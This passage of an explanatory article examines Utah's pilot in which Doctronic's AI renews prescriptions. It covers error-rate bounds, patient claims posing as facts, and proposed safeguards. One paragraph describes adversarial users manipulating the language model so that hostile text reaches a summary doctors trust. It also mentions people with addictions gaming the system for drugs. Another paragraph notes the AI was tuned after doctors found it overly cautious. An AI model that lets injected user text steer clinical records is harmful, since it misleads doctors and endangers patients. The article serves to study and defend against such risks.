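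Doctronic had supported its application with a different study, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The two rates can differ because doctors who disagree about the cause of a cough can still recommend the same treatment. Both founders are among the study's authors. The study provides little evidence about renewals, because deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days is a different task from treating a new complaint.

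After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as at most a minor-to-moderate risk. These results are encouraging, but a doctor was checking every renewal. The office considers it too early for firm conclusions and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

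### How much 250 clean renewals can prove

Suppose doctors review *n* independent renewals and find no serious error. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the 95% upper bound, is:

`upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

If 250 renewals contain no serious errors, the upper bound on the true rate of serious errors is about 1.2%. At that rate, a run of 250 clean renewals would occur only about 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 cases can't establish that. At 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

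| Serious error rate to rule out | Clean renewals needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the next 1,000 renewals were also clean, the bound would fall to 0.24%. But patients could already be taking the drug by the time a doctor reviewed those renewals.

The limit we can put on each drug class's serious error rate depends on whether the 250 renewals are counted per class or in total. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean 2,250 reviews and, if all were clean, an upper bound of 1.2% for every class. With 250 patients in total, some classes may include very few patients. If ten of the patients took drugs that prevent blood clots, ten clean renewals would be compatible with a serious error rate of up to 26% for those drugs.

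The formula also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If Doctronic's reviewers caught only a third of them, as physicians did with the faulty message drafts, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6% even if the reviewers found no serious errors in 250 renewals.

Finally, the result applies only to the version that the doctors reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to cases where doctors found it overly cautious. That may well help patients, but the extra approvals would be for cases that the old version never approved, so the earlier clean result wouldn't apply to them.

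None of this shows that the AI is worse than a busy clinic. Oskowitz has called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but nobody has published a comparison that tests this. Such a comparison would put the same requests through Doctronic and an ordinary refill queue, then have independent doctors with the full records check both sets of decisions for errors.

### When a patient's word becomes a fact

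Much of the AI's assessment depends on what patients tell it, and some will misremember or have a reason to lie. For example, a person who wants to avoid an appointment could say that their blood pressure has been fine. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes a concern that people with addictions could manipulate the system to get drugs. Google's simulated patients in *ResidencyRL* also lied, but their answers did not lead to real prescriptions.

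A patient might say that his last kidney test was normal when he never had one. If the AI's summary then records "kidney function normal", the reviewing doctor could easily mistake the patient's claim for a laboratory result.

A renewal can create evidence for the next one. Suppose a hospital doctor stops a patient's blood thinner after a bleed, but nobody cancels the old prescription. The patient misunderstands and asks Doctronic to renew it. The bottle is genuine, and the pharmacy data still show the prescription as active. Once the pharmacy dispenses the renewal, the data will also show a more recent fill, so an emergency doctor who looks up the patient's drugs will have more reason to believe the patient should be taking the blood thinner.

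Deliberate attacks are another risk, because a language model receives the patient's messages and its developer's instructions as text in the same conversation. Outside testers reported potential vulnerabilities to adversarial users. The state's office replied that the programme's safeguards substantially limit the risk of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. These protections are sensible, but they address which drugs a user can obtain and don't guarantee that a hostile user's text will stay out of a summary that a doctor trusts.

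The issue will grow as Utah expands its programme. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced in October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much like Doctronic, and Nolla Health's system will prescribe acne treatments to new patients. Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis codes from a patient's answers to a pelvic health questionnaire and to draft an exercise plan from those codes. Licensed physical therapists will review the plans at first. If a code reaches the patient's record without its source, other clinicians will see a diagnosis without knowing that it was based only on a questionnaire.

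### Evidence that doesn't come from the patient

The cheapest defence is to keep the source attached to each statement. FHIR has fields for this. An allergy that only the patient has reported could look like this in simplified form:

`AllergyIntolerance {"substance": "penicillin", "verificationStatus": "unconfirmed", "asserter": "Patient/204"}`

Summaries also need to show which information comes only from the patient. "Patient reports a normal kidney test; no result seen" is longer than "kidney function normal", but it lets the doctor see that the result is missing and ask for it. Labeling a statement as patient-reported doesn't make it true, so the software also needs evidence from another source for anything that could change the decision.

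Surescripts supplies pharmacy data, which cover part of a patient's medical history. If a patient photographs an old bottle of 40 mg tablets after her doctor has lowered the dose to 20 mg, the data should show the newer prescription. But they don't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, reactions after a single dose, or a doctor's decision to stop a drug, which a full record could supply. In May, the state's office considered requiring either access to a full record or a free telehealth appointment for renewal, but decided that this would exclude too many of the people the programme is meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic offer patients both options and record why anyone declines.

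Restricting the drug list limits the damage when a false answer gets past every check. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, along with the rest of its class. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, it proposed asking patients before every refill about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, with a doctor taking over if they answered yes to any question. Because a patient can answer no to every question, truthfully or not, the office also proposed a doctor's visit at about 90 days, reviews twice a year after that, and current laboratory values on file before Doctronic releases the drug.
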